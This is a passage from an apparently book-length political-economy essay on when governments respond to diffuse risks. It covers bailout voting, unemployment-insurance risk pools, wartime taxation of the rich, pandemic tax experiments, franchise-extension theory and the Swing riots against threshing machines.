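*Stock ownership US Congress influenced voting on bailout* (2010) reports an earlier version of the research, which covered 555 listed financial firms, 295 of which received government money. Firms whose shares politicians owned were more likely to get help, got more of it and got it sooner. That result is less convincing, because politicians probably prefer to invest in large, well-known banks that the Treasury would have rescued anyway. *Private Interests of Public Officials* (2020) covers all the major House votes on intervention in finance around the crisis and also concludes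 that members' holdings affect how they vote.

Exposure through a relative gives a cleaner test. The economist Ebonya Washington compared members of Congress with the same number of children but different numbers of daughters. Since parents rarely choose a child's sex, any difference in voting should come from the daughters. In work published in 2008, Washington found that each daughter made a member more likely to cast liberal votes, especially on reproductive rights, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *The Daughters Vote*. But with more data, covering twenty Congresses from 1981 onward, having daughters made no difference to how legislators voted on women's issues. So the evidence is strongest where members stood to lose money themselves, and even that evidence cannot wholly rule out other explanations.

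The bank rescue of October 2008 also shows how lawmakers' personal exposure affects who benefits from a quick response. Members of Congress who owned shares stood to lose money as prices fell, and the programme's main element put up to $250 billion into banks. Few of these members were likely to lose their homes, and the quick response did much less for families facing foreclosure.

### How evenly a risk is spread

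The political scientist Philipp Rehm has the best-developed account of what happens when risk reaches ordinary well-off voters. *Social Policy by Popular Demand* (2011) argues that people judge unemployment insurance partly as redistribution and partly as protection against losing their own jobs. Their support therefore depends on how their risk compares with the average in the pool. Two countries with the same unemployment rate can have very different politics if the risk is concentrated in a few occupations in one of them.

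Suppose the average worker has a 6 per cent chance of spending the year out of work. Everyone with a job earns $30,000, and a person without one can raise $10,000 from savings and family. To cover its costs, an insurance scheme that pays $15,000 to each unemployed person must collect 6 per cent of that, or $900, from everybody. In one country all workers face the same 6 per cent risk. In another, 70 per cent of workers face a 3 per cent risk and the other 30 per cent face a 13 per cent risk, which also averages 6 per cent.

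| | Uneven country: safer 70% | Uneven country: riskier 30% | Even country: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of unemployment | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| Contribution | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Average benefit they can expect | $450 | $1,950 | $900 |
| Most they would willingly pay | about $810 | about $3,280 | about $1,590 |

In the uneven country, 70 per cent of voters pay in twice as much as they expect to draw. In the even country everyone expects to break even, so the vote depends on risk aversion, people's willingness to pay extra to avoid a disaster. The last row uses a standard assumption in economics, that a given percentage fall in income hurts equally at any level. Under that assumption, safer workers in the uneven country value the cover at $810, which is more than the $450 they expect to get back but less than the $900 charge, so they vote against it. Nobody in the even country votes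 against it. The majority against it in the uneven country is fragile, since a worker whose risk was just 3.4 per cent would vote yes.

Rehm measures the spread of risk with the Gini coefficient of unemployment rates by occupation. The coefficient runs from zero, when everyone has the same amount of something, to one, when a single person has it all. In the example it is 0.35 for the uneven country and zero for the even one. Across rich democracies, Rehm found that benefits replace a larger share of lost wages where unemployment risk is more equally distributed. That share varies widely. The *Introduction* (2016) to Rehm's later book contrasts Switzerland, where an unemployed worker receives almost 80 per cent of the previous wage, with Ireland, where the worker receives less than half. *Social risk and social insurance* (2007) had already argued that demand for unemployment insurance depends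 on the distribution of risk as well as income.

Surveys show a similar pattern. Rehm (2016) reports in *Risk Pools and Social Policy Generosity* that 98 per cent of citizens hold the government responsible for health care for the sick and 96.1 per cent for a decent living standard for the old, but only 67.8 per cent for the unemployed. Nearly everyone expects to be ill or old some day, but many people in secure jobs do not expect to be unemployed.

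*Insecure Alliances* (2012), by Rehm, Jacob Hacker and Mark Schlesinger, considers income as well as risk. Low earners tend to favour the welfare state because they pay less towards it, and people in insecure jobs favour it because they may need it. The breadth of support depends on how much the two groups overlap. If 30 per cent of voters are low-paid, 30 per cent are insecure, and they are the same people, 30 per cent of voters have a reason to support insurance. If pay and insecurity are unrelated, 51 per cent do, made up of the low-paid 30 per cent and three-tenths of the other 70. The paper compared support for unemployment insurance across countries and support for different programmes within the United States. In both comparisons, support was broader and opinion less polarised where low income and insecurity overlapped less. The finding that better-paid workers in routine jobs are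 especially keen on redistribution fits this logic, as does the current interest in whether AI will threaten white-collar work.

Hacker and Rehm (2022), in *Reducing Risk as well as Inequality*, combined surveys that follow the same people over time in 21 democracies and found that large income losses occur at every level of income and education. Averages by occupation hide this, because two accountants can have very different employers. They also don't measure how likely people think they are to lose income, which is presumably what moves them to vote.

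Another reason for caution is that the comparison covers only a couple of dozen countries, which differ in many ways besides risk. Causation may also run the other way, since generous benefits and the job protection that often goes with them can change who becomes unemployed. Most importantly, a correlation between risk and generosity at one moment does not measure how long governments take to respond.

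The Great Depression is the obvious case for studying timing, because it made almost everyone less secure within a few years. *Crises and Social Policy* (2016), another chapter of Rehm's book, describes how American unemployment rose from 1–3 per cent in 1929 to about 25 per cent in 1933, while the stock market lost almost 90 per cent of its value and wiped out the savings of many people who had felt financially secure. The Social Security Act of 1935, which created old-age and unemployment insurance, passed with more than 80 per cent of the votes in each house. But it came nearly six years after the crash, and regular monthly pensions began only in 1940. The chapter acknowledges that other forces contributed, including a new faith in the competence of the federal government, and it is not possible to tell from a single country how much each one mattered.

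### Does policy follow the rich?

Rehm assumes that governments give voters roughly what they want. If governments listen mainly to the rich, a risk that reaches the middle class but not the rich may not change policy much. Gilens and Page tested this assumption in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 survey questions on proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, recorded which interest groups took sides, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

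Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. When they included all the groups together, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Within four years, the government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured, so even proposals popular with the affluent failed more often than not.

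The main difficulty is that the rich and the middle class usually agree. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, a summary from an Oxford research project, gives the correlation between their preferences in these data as 0.94. Because the groups differ so little, a regression has little evidence for separating their influence, and small errors in measuring one group's opinions can make the other look more influential. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens, and pointed out that it explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The political scientists Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found only 185 cases in the same data where majorities of the two groups took opposite sides, and the rich got their way in 53 per cent of them.

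The affluent win only 53 per cent of the time, which suggests that the government does not ignore everyone else. The comparison leaves out the views of people at the bottom, so it offers little evidence about how the government responds to them.

Similar patterns appear outside America. Elkjær and Klitgaard's *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2021) pooled 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy appears to reflect the preferences of the rich better than those of others, though the results vary considerably with the statistical model. WEALTHPOL reports very similar findings in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. Elections there involve far less private money than American ones, so campaign donations are probably not the whole explanation. In *Political Inequality in Affluent Democracies*, written for the Social Science Research Council, Larry Bartels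 argues that older research overlooked such inequalities because it treated public opinion as a single block.

For a diffuse technological shock, the dispute matters most when the losers have middle incomes, like the American factory workers who lost out to Chinese imports. If Gilens and Page are right, such people need allies among the affluent. If their critics are right, the losers' numbers may be enough, provided they recognise the threat in time. Under either reading, a group like the weavers, who were poor and, by 1840, outnumbered, would have little influence.

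### Buying a way out

People in power do not always act when they are at risk themselves. Leaded petrol endangered nearly everyone, including legislators. In the late 1970s, 88 per cent of American children aged one to five had blood lead above the level that health officials later adopted as a cause for concern. The rich could not easily avoid the exposure, yet it took about fifty years for the federal government to limit lead in petrol, partly because parents had no way of noticing the harm, whereas legislators at Westminster in 1858 could smell the Thames.

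Other elites have noticed a danger and escaped it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who dislike what an organisation provides can complain or leave, and that an easy exit can weaken the pressure for reform because the people most able to demand better are often the first to go. During the Great Plague of 1665, which killed an estimated 100,000 Londoners in 18 months, King Charles II and the court left the city, and Parliament met in Oxford and passed no new plague law that session. Likewise, in the bank rescue, members of Congress who had already sold their financial shares voted like people who had never been at risk. In 1858 Parliament considered leaving Westminster, but that would have meant abandoning a costly new building, and masking the smell had not worked.

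American health insurance shows how private insurance can delay a public response for decades. Doctors, businesses and conservatives blocked a national scheme in the New Deal years, and employer insurance grew in its place, according to *Live At Your Own Risk*, an In These Times article that draws on Hacker's work. In 1940 roughly one American in ten had health insurance; by 1960 most did. Sickness remained a risk for every income group, which on Rehm's reasoning should have made national insurance popular, but the middle class now had cover through their jobs. In 1965 Congress insured the retired, whom employers mostly did not cover, and some of the poor. Workers whose employers offered no insurance waited until 2010 for a law that helped most of them buy it.

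## When taxing the winners can be called fair compensation

In 1835 William Gillon failed to persuade the Commons that the weavers deserved as much as the slave-owners. But arguments that compare how the state treats different groups have sometimes made well-off people pay for harms they did not share. A compensatory argument holds that the rich should pay more because the state favoured them or spared them a burden. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage attribute most of the steep rise in taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to such arguments. Their strongest evidence comes from the two world wars. Their critics mostly accept the numbers but dispute the explanation.

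### Three ideas of a fair tax

Scheve and Stasavage begin *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the first chapter of their 2016 book, with the principle that the state should treat citizens as equals, which few people in a democracy reject. People who share this principle still want different taxes. Some want a single rate for everyone, just as each person gets one vote. Others argue from ability to pay, saying that the rich should pay a higher rate because each extra pound of tax is a smaller sacrifice for them.

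A flat tax of 20 per cent takes £4,000 from a dock worker who earns £20,000 a year and £40,000 from a shipowner who earns £200,000. This satisfies supporters of equal treatment, but supporters of ability to pay object that the worker has lost a winter's heating and the owner has lost some savings. If war breaks out and the government conscripts the worker, exempts the owner as too old and charters all his ships, supporters of equal treatment have their own reason to tax the owner more heavily. A flat tax would leave in place an inequality that the state created.

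According to Scheve and Stasavage, this is why the compensatory argument moves policy when the other two arguments only balance each other. People who believe in ability to pay already want to tax the rich, but visible favouritism by the state also wins over people who normally oppose doing so. Left-wing parties take up the argument, and right-wing parties make concessions to stay electable. When the favouritism ends, so does the argument, and politics returns to the old dispute, in which the rich usually pay not much more than everyone else.

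The argument for taxing the winners as compensation is limited, because the simplest answer to an unfair privilege is to abolish it. For example, a government that subsidises private jets can end the subsidy. Compensation through the tax system makes most sense when the government has to treat people unequally, as it does when it needs an army.

The idea that taxing the winners can be fair compensation predates the mass army. As Mariana Alvarado recounts in *Compensation and Tax Fairness*, the economist Edwin Seligman described two versions in 1893. The narrow one held that a progressive income tax could make up for taxes on everyday goods, which take a larger share of a poor family's income. The general one covered any difference in wealth that came from the state's "own acts of omission and commission". Seligman thought the general version unworkable. Conscription was later an act of the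 state that everyone could see.

### Two centuries of top rates

Scheve and Stasavage collected the top rates of income and inheritance tax from 1800 to 2013 in 20 countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America. A top rate applies only to the last slice of a very large income, so it can overstate what rich people pay. Scheve and Stasavage also had records of actual payments for six countries, and in most cases these moved with the top rate.

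Scheve told an interviewer, in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, that no country's top rate of income tax had exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. That is probably a slight simplification, since top rates in the countries that stayed out of the First World War already averaged about 10 per cent in 1913.

Top tax rates rose much more during the First World War in countries that mobilised for it than in those that did not. Hemel, a law professor, gives the averages in *Taxation as Compensation*, his review of the book. The top rate went from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920 in countries that mobilised, and from 10 to 17 per cent in the others, a difference of 52 percentage points between the two increases. The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates started higher and partly because countries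 that did not mobilise raised theirs too. Some top rates passed 90 per cent.

The usual rival explanations for taxing the rich are that the poor have more votes in a democracy, or that a left-wing government is in power. *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015) tests both against war mobilisation, using data at five-year intervals from 1816 to 2010. The table shows the estimated change in the top income tax rate, in percentage points, after allowing for average income and changes common to all countries.

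| What changed | Comparing each country with its own past | Comparing countries that had the same rate five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation for war | +18.4 | +15.1 |
| Votes for all men | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Left-wing government | +1.7 | +1.6 |

The effects of left-wing government and the small positive effect of votes for all men cannot be distinguished from zero. The estimates for war are smaller than the 52-point gap because they average over every mobilisation since 1816, including the Second World War. Rising inequality was no better an explanation, since high inequality did not tend to come before rises in top rates. High top rates did tend to come before falls in inequality.

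Once governments had conscripted their people, they could change taxes within months. Canada entered the war in August 1914 with a volunteer army and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt, adding a tax on war profits in 1916. Its finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July, which became law by September. In that autumn's election the Liberals complained that conscription took "human life only", and the governing Unionists promised to conscript wealth as well. The income tax took three years to become law if we count from Canada's entry into the war, but four months if we count from the announcement of conscription. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and began conscription in May. By October, Congress had raised the top income tax rate from 15 to 67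 per cent.

How long the high rates lasted is more surprising. Britain's top rate was still 60 per cent in 1920 and 1921, after the fighting had stopped. America's stayed above 90 per cent for more than a decade after the Korean War armistice of 1953, then fell to 70 as the country sent more troops to Vietnam. The economist Juliana Londoño-Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), found that wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served made taxes substantially more progressive, and that the effect outlasted the wars. But the effect did fade. In the comparison between countries that started from the same rate, about 78 per cent of any difference remained five years later, which implies that about half of a wartime rise would be left after 15 years.

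Top rates then fell across rich countries, even as government revenue grew from an average of 20 per cent of national income in 1950 to 43 per cent. Scheve and Stasavage found no sign that governments cut top income tax rates because growth had slowed or because capital could move abroad. American campaign donations also cannot explain why Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden did so in 2004. Scheve and Stasavage argue that the compensatory argument lost its force when the wars ended, which left high rates with few persuasive defenders.

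### Did war simply require money?

Governments at war need revenue, and the rich have more money to tax. The Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of the book, points out that historians of American taxation usually name revenue as the main concern of policy in both wars. In 1939 only 7 per cent of American workers paid federal income tax; by 1944, 66 per cent did. The government also wanted to curb spending before it pushed up prices, and to make civilians feel part of the war. On this view, Congress may have needed the 88 per cent rate it set in 1942 on incomes above $200,000 to get everyone else to accept a tax they had never paid before.

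Scheve and Stasavage reply that the need for money explains why taxes rose but not who paid them, and that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. British figures support their point about who paid. The table shows all taxes as a percentage of income, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
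| £100 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| £500 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| £1,000 | 5 | 17 | 12 | 32 |
| £10,000 | 8 | 43 | 39 | 68 |
| £50,000 | 8 | 51 | 57 | 91 |

In 1913 a very rich man in Britain paid a share of his income in tax only slightly larger than a labourer's. Five years later he paid about five times the labourer's share, and most of that difference remained through two decades of peace. Britain clearly chose to tax the rich most heavily, but we can't tell why from these figures.

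Scheve and Stasavage look for the reasons in what politicians said, classifying speeches about income tax in the British Parliament by their main argument. Compensatory arguments made up less than 6 per cent of the claims about fairness before the war and 62 per cent during it. David Lloyd George, then the Chancellor, was already using one in 1914, when he predicted that men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions". Britain did not conscript anyone until 1916, so the argument required only unequal sacrifice, not compulsion.

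Hemel doubts this evidence because the category of compensatory speeches includes claims about soldiers' sacrifice, claims about war profits and the old complaint about taxes on consumption, so we can't tell from the total which of them persuaded anyone. Hemel also argues that if young men were risking their lives, everyone who stayed at home owed something, including the poor. Scheve and Stasavage partly answer this objection by noting that the rich could get exemptions more easily, older men owned more of the wealth, and owners of capital profited from the government's orders. Finally, Hemel asks why men who had fought in the Second World War should have faced tax rates of 90 per cent in middle age, when on the compensatory view the country owed them something.

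Most importantly, Hemel suggests that the fairness argument may have mattered less than bargaining power. Mass armies made able-bodied young men scarce, and most of them were not rich. They could demand a lot in return for serving, and politicians then described the bargain as fairness. Some of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates fit this explanation as well as they fit theirs. In one of their two models, mobilisation raised the top rate by about 27 points under left-wing governments and 11 under others, although in the other model the difference was too uncertain to rely on. A left-wing party might have made the fairness argument better, or it might have had more power to raise the tax.

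Whether bargaining power or fairness arguments produced the high tax rates of the 1920s and 1940s matters for workers who lose out to a technology. The state cannot do without conscripts, but displaced weavers or welders have little to withhold. If bargaining power produced those rates, a good fairness argument would not be enough to repeat them.

Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and argue that war sets off a struggle in which the conscripted poor demand higher taxes on the rich, while the rich, who expect to lose wealth in the war, demand lower ones. In their account, taxes on the rich rise only when the rich lack the resources to stop them. *War mobilization or war destruction?* reports that governments raised taxes on the rich less where the war had badly damaged factories and other capital, because they needed investors to rebuild. Taken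 together, these findings imply that destruction has opposing effects, since it weakens the rich but also gives governments a reason to spare them. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, argues that comparisons of national tax rates cannot isolate why the rates rose.

### Asking people directly

Experiments with individuals can isolate a reason for people's opinions about taxes, but not for government policy. Alvarado ran one in the United States in October 2017 and in Australia, Chile and Argentina in February 2020. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary taxpayers and chose which should pay the higher rate. The experiment randomly varied each taxpayer's income, the share of it spent on sales tax, and its source, which could be effort, luck, family background or a benefit from the state, such as a government bailout of the person's business. Because these features varied independently, Alvarado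 could separate a preference for taxing rich people from a preference for taxing those whom the state had favoured.

Alvarado kept 6,341 respondents after removing people who had rushed through the survey. Income mattered most to them, as the ability-to-pay argument would predict. But changing the source of income from effort to a state benefit made a person 21 to 33 percentage points more likely to get the higher tax rate, depending on the country. In all four countries, a state benefit counted for more than luck. For many respondents it also outweighed income, and 18 to 30 per cent of the choices based on a state benefit put the higher rate on the poorer of the two people.

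For anyone trying to pass a law, the most useful result is how the left and right compared. In every country but Australia, people on the left were more likely than people on the right to choose the high earner to pay more tax. Alvarado found no consistent difference between left and right in any country on taxing people more because they had benefited from the state. Even people who thought everyone should pay the same rate, between 19 and 29 per cent of each sample, wanted to tax people more if the state had favoured them. However, the experiment forced respondents to choose, so it measured whom they would tax more heavily, not how heavily. It also took place without any opposing campaign.

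*Perceptions of Corruption and Preferences for Redistributive Policies* reports a survey experiment in eight Latin American countries. Learning about public corruption and tax evasion by elites increased support for taxing rich households relative to middle-class ones, but not for broader tax-funded redistribution. Resentment of privilege may therefore help to pass a tax on the rich without helping to pass the benefits that losers need.

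Reminding people that the state should treat everyone equally can also backfire by lowering support for taxing the rich. In *Equal Treatment and the Inelasticity of Tax Policy to Rising Inequality*, Scheve and Stasavage (2021) surveyed people in Germany, Britain and the United States and found that those with stronger beliefs in equal treatment were less keen to tax the rich. When they presented some Americans with the idea of giving extra votes to the better educated, respondents' belief in equal treatment grew stronger and their support for progressive taxes fell. Presumably this violation of equality brought the principle to mind without giving people any reason to think that the rich owed money.

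### The pandemic as a test without a war

The compensatory argument is of little use for technological change if it works only in wars. The political scientist Julian Limberg has argued that it also led to higher taxes on the rich after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments rescued banks while poorer households suffered most from the recession. But Scheve and Stasavage doubt that a bank bailout can justify taxing people in other industries, and Hemel agrees that it would at most justify taking back some of Wall Street's profits.

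Covid-19 was a better test, because it hit whole populations and governments visibly distributed the burdens. Low-paid people were more exposed to infection and unemployment, better-paid people could more easily work from home, and many of the richest grew richer. Alvarado, Pablo Querubin, Scheve and Stasavage used it for an experiment with nearly 4,000 people in Britain, which they describe in *When do people support taxing the rich?*. They divided respondents at random into four groups:

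| What respondents read | Effect on support for taxing the rich |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Comparison group |
| The pandemic had unequal effects | No increase |
| The same, and the government's lockdowns were responsible | Increase |
| The same, and the government was responsible because it had not taxed excess profits | Increase |

All three informed groups learned about inequality, so the government's role must have made the difference. Those who read about that role were also more likely to call compensatory policies fair. In the last row, a failure to act counts as a kind of favour, which widens the theory a good deal. Governments fail to tax windfalls far more often than they conscript armies, and a tax on AI companies' profits might be justified on the same ground. The findings call for some caution because two of the four researchers had proposed the theory, and because respondents heard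 no politician reply that lockdowns saved lives or that shareholders had taken risks.

Studies of how the pandemic itself affected opinion are less encouraging. Williamson (2023), in *Covid-19 and Preferences for Progressive Taxation*, studied Illinois's November 2020 referendum on replacing its flat income tax of 4.95 per cent with graduated rates, which would have reached at least 7.75 per cent on income above $250,000. Supporters argued that essential workers should not pay the same rate as millionaires. Williamson compared postal districts and found that support was 1.6 percentage points higher in a district at the 75th percentile of recorded cases than in one at the 25th. Districts that were poorer, less white and more dependent on hotels and restaurants accounted for most of the link.

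The same districts had shown no such pattern in the state's 2014 advisory vote on a tax on millionaires, which makes it more likely that the pandemic changed some minds. But the amendment needed 60 per cent and got 46.7, a gap far larger than the swing of 1.6 points.

Surveys differ on whether exposure to the virus was associated with more support for progressive taxes. Williamson cites one by Rees-Jones and colleagues, who found that Americans in badly hit areas were more supportive of a stronger safety net, but not reliably more supportive of taxing high incomes. Another, by Klemm and Mauro, found that people who had suffered serious illness or lost a job because of the virus were more in favour of progressive tax reform.

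In March and April 2020, the economist Alexander Cappelen and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 Americans about their moral views, first asking a randomly chosen half about the pandemic. According to the Economics Observatory's *Solidarity and fairness in times of crisis*, the reminder made people more willing to put society's problems ahead of their own, but also more tolerant of inequality that came from luck. The second effect suggests that a crisis could weaken support for taxing windfalls, perhaps because people who have just watched a virus strike at random find both bad and good luck easier to accept.

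Alvarado and colleagues' British result could explain why exposure alone had so little effect. A person who falls ill learns that the pandemic is dangerous but not whether the state has favoured the rich, so someone else has to make that case.

### Why the taxes rarely followed

*Public support for tax policies in COVID-19 times* (2022) found fairly high support in Luxembourg for new wealth and inheritance taxes to pay for the pandemic, and low support for higher taxes on income or consumption. Gaspar, Keen and colleagues (2021) also backed the idea of taxing the rich in *A COVID-19 Recovery Contribution*, an International Monetary Fund paper, and warned that governments risked unrest if they seemed to have favoured rich individuals and companies. Argentina passed a one-off levy on its largest fortunes in December 2020, about nine months after its first lockdown. Few other countries did the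 same.

Alvarado and colleagues blame political leaders for not making the compensatory argument, even though it had a basis in fact. During the First World War, the Labour Party campaigned for the "conscription of wealth", and its opponents had to respond. In Illinois, by contrast, the governor and the press argued largely from ability to pay, which divides left from right. A few campaigners made the case about essential workers, but it was not central to the campaign.

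Leaders had reason to hold back in 2020, because governments could borrow very cheaply and did not need new taxes to pay for relief. This supports the critics who say that wartime tax rates reflected a need for money. Cheap borrowing also delayed the argument over who should pay until lockdowns were ending and the unequal burden was becoming less visible.

Taxes also had to get past veto points, stages at which one body can stop a law. The 60 per cent rule in Illinois was one. In Germany, the centre-left parties campaigned in 2021 for higher taxes on the rich, partly to repay pandemic debts, but then needed the liberal Free Democrats as partners to form a government. The Free Democrats had promised to oppose any increase, and the three parties agreed to rule out tax increases before they took office. In wartime, leaders of rival parties had often governed together, and the parties of the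 right had more to fear from seeming to shirk.

### Losses that were nobody's fault

Governments that would not tax the winners still spent heavily on the losers. The argument for relief is that people deserve help when they lose income through no fault of their own. It is related to the compensatory argument but easier to make, because nobody has to show that the state favoured anyone. If the government borrows the money, no organised group is taxed to pay for the relief.

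Researchers call the underlying judgement deservingness, and it applies to both gains and losses. In Alvarado's experiment, people whose income came from effort were the least likely to get the higher tax rate, and people whose income came from luck were more likely to get it. Losses are judged by whether the person could have avoided them.

*Distributional preferences in a global pandemic* describes a survey experiment from early 2021 that shows how people in Britain and Australia applied this judgement to pandemic relief. Some 5,300 people chose between relief packages whose contents varied at random. The most popular element was a generous and lasting wage subsidy, paid through employers to keep people in their jobs. Payment holidays on debts were less popular, and people tended to oppose central bank support for large firms and banks. Both countries had conservative governments and no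 tradition of generous benefits.

Self-interest does not explain the pattern well, since people who had lost income, had fallen ill or lived in badly infected areas were no more supportive than others. Left-wing respondents and people who thought inequality was high were more supportive of wage subsidies. The study's explanation is that few voters suspected the recipients of laziness, because the virus seemed to spread losses at random or to hit vulnerable people hardest. The eligibility rules also helped. Workers generally needed to have had a job before the pandemic, and Australia excluded many temporary migrants, which reassured voters who worried about outsiders but left the migrants worse off.

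Support for relief of this kind can be short-lived. Yotam Margalit found that Americans who lost their jobs in the Great Recession became more favourable to redistribution, but that the change wore off once they found work again. Rees-Jones and colleagues found that changes in attitudes to the safety net lasted longer, for almost a year after people's early experiences of the pandemic.

The no-fault argument is much weaker when a technological shock is slow. In 2020 millions of people lost work in the same weeks because of the same virus, and often on government orders. When a trade declines over 20 years, workers lose their jobs at different times, and someone can always say that they should have seen it coming and retrained.

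## When mass protest makes elites afraid

Displaced workers lack the bargaining power of conscripts, but they can still frighten those in power. Mass protest here means strikes, riots or demonstrations large enough for those in power to see as a threat. It differs from war mobilisation, in which the state assembles the crowd. Economists have a formal theory of why such a threat should win concessions from rulers, and England in 1830 is a good test of it because the rioters were attacking a machine that had taken their work. The threat seems to have hastened a law, though the law gave the rioters nothing.

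### Why a promise of help may not be enough

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who governed Britain and much of Europe gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that they did this to avoid revolution, because no smaller concession would have been credible.

In their model a rich minority governs a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise, and the rulers give them nothing. Now and then, perhaps after a bad harvest or a lost war, the poor become able to revolt. If they do, they take over the economy, although the fighting destroys part of it. To prevent a revolt, the rulers can keep power and pay the poor out of taxes, or they can extend the vote, which lets the poor majority set taxes permanently. The rulers would rather pay, since they can stop once the danger has passed. The poor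 know this, so a payment satisfies them only if they expect to be able to revolt again soon.

Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income, *Y* the average income in the country and *T* the most that taxation can add to a poor person's income in a year. (*T* has a ceiling because the rich would move their capital out of reach of very high taxes.) The poor make up a share *λ* of the population, and a share *μ* of the economy survives a revolution, so each poor person would then receive *μY/λ* a year. The chance that the threat returns in any given year is *q*, and people value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's. Payments made only in threatening years are worth as much to a poor person as a steady income of *y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]*. The rulers cannot buy peace with payments alone if

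*μY/λ > y + T × [1 − β(1 − q)]*

The poor can count on payments nearly every year when *q* is close to one, but on only one payment when it is close to zero. Extending the vote gives them *y + T* every year, and it prevents a revolution as long as this amount exceeds *μY/λ*.

Suppose three-quarters of the people earn £20 a year and the rest earn £180, which makes the average £60. The highest workable tax takes half of everyone's income and shares the proceeds equally, so a poor person pays £10 and receives £30. A revolution would destroy 55 per cent of the economy, and *β* is 0.9.

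| What the rulers or the poor do | Yearly value to a poor person |
|---|---|
| Rulers concede nothing | £20 |
| Rulers pay when threatened, and the threat returns one year in ten | £23.80 |
| The poor revolt | £36 |
| Rulers pay when threatened, and the threat returns nine years in ten | £38.20 |
| Rulers extend the vote | £40 |

If the poor are rarely dangerous, they would rather revolt when they can than accept payments, and only giving them the vote will stop them. Each rich person's income then falls from £180 to £120, which is better than losing everything in a revolt. If the poor are dangerous nine years in ten, payments are enough. In this example, payments stop being enough when the poor are dangerous in fewer than about 78 years out of 100.

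So a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because its rulers' promises are more believable. Acemoglu and Robinson offer this as one reason Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without sharing power, while Britain and France extended the vote. The German case is not a perfect fit, since all men over 25 could vote for the imperial parliament after 1870, although the elite kept control of the government.

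Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to their *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?* paper. One weakness of the original solution is that poor people who felt certain of getting the vote at the next threat might accept a single payment now, leaving the rulers no reason to concede. In the example, this problem arises when the threat returns in between 26 and 78 years out of 100, and one can then say only that the rulers will concede with some probability. The case in which the threat returns one year in ten is unaffected.

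Two assumptions matter more for the history. One is that rulers cannot take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis-Napoleon seized power the next year. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) allow for such reversals in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, arguing that the rich may mount a coup because democracy costs them more. They also argue that unrest is most likely in recessions, when people give up least by joining in. The other assumption is that any attempted revolution succeeds, so the rulers in the model never consider sending in the army.

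### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Threshing, or beating grain from its husk, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income in the early nineteenth century. A machine invented in 1786 let a worker thresh about five times as much grain if it was driven by horses and ten times as much if it was driven by water. Farmers bought many more of these machines after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable.

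The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, demanded money from farmers and parsons, and sent threatening letters signed with the invented name "Captain Swing". In the second half of 1830 alone, they attacked 514 threshing machines.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots, since harvests had also been poor and many labourers had lost the use of common land. There was no register of the machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, added those listed in farming surveys, and found machines in about 5 per cent of England and Wales's 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot between 1830 and 1832 was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent in the others. Winter unemployment was also higher where machines had spread, at 7.6 per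 cent against 5.5, but summer unemployment was not.

Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying threshing machines, which would make a simple comparison of parishes with more and fewer machines misleading. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Only wheat was worth threshing by machine, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to the labourers' mood. Soil had no relation to unrest before 1830. On the soil comparison, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the simple comparison gives less than 0.4.

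The larger figure is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth's data suggest why it is so high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine advertised in the newspapers, so each recorded machine probably stands for several unrecorded ones. The evidence that machines caused riots is therefore much better than the evidence on how many riots each machine caused.

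The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. These results rest on simple comparisons, and Caprettini and Voth call them tentative, but they help explain the contrast with the hand-loom weavers, whose pay fell over three decades while they worked at home. Farm labourers lost work in the same months as their neighbours, to a machine they could all see in a local barn.

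### The election of 1831

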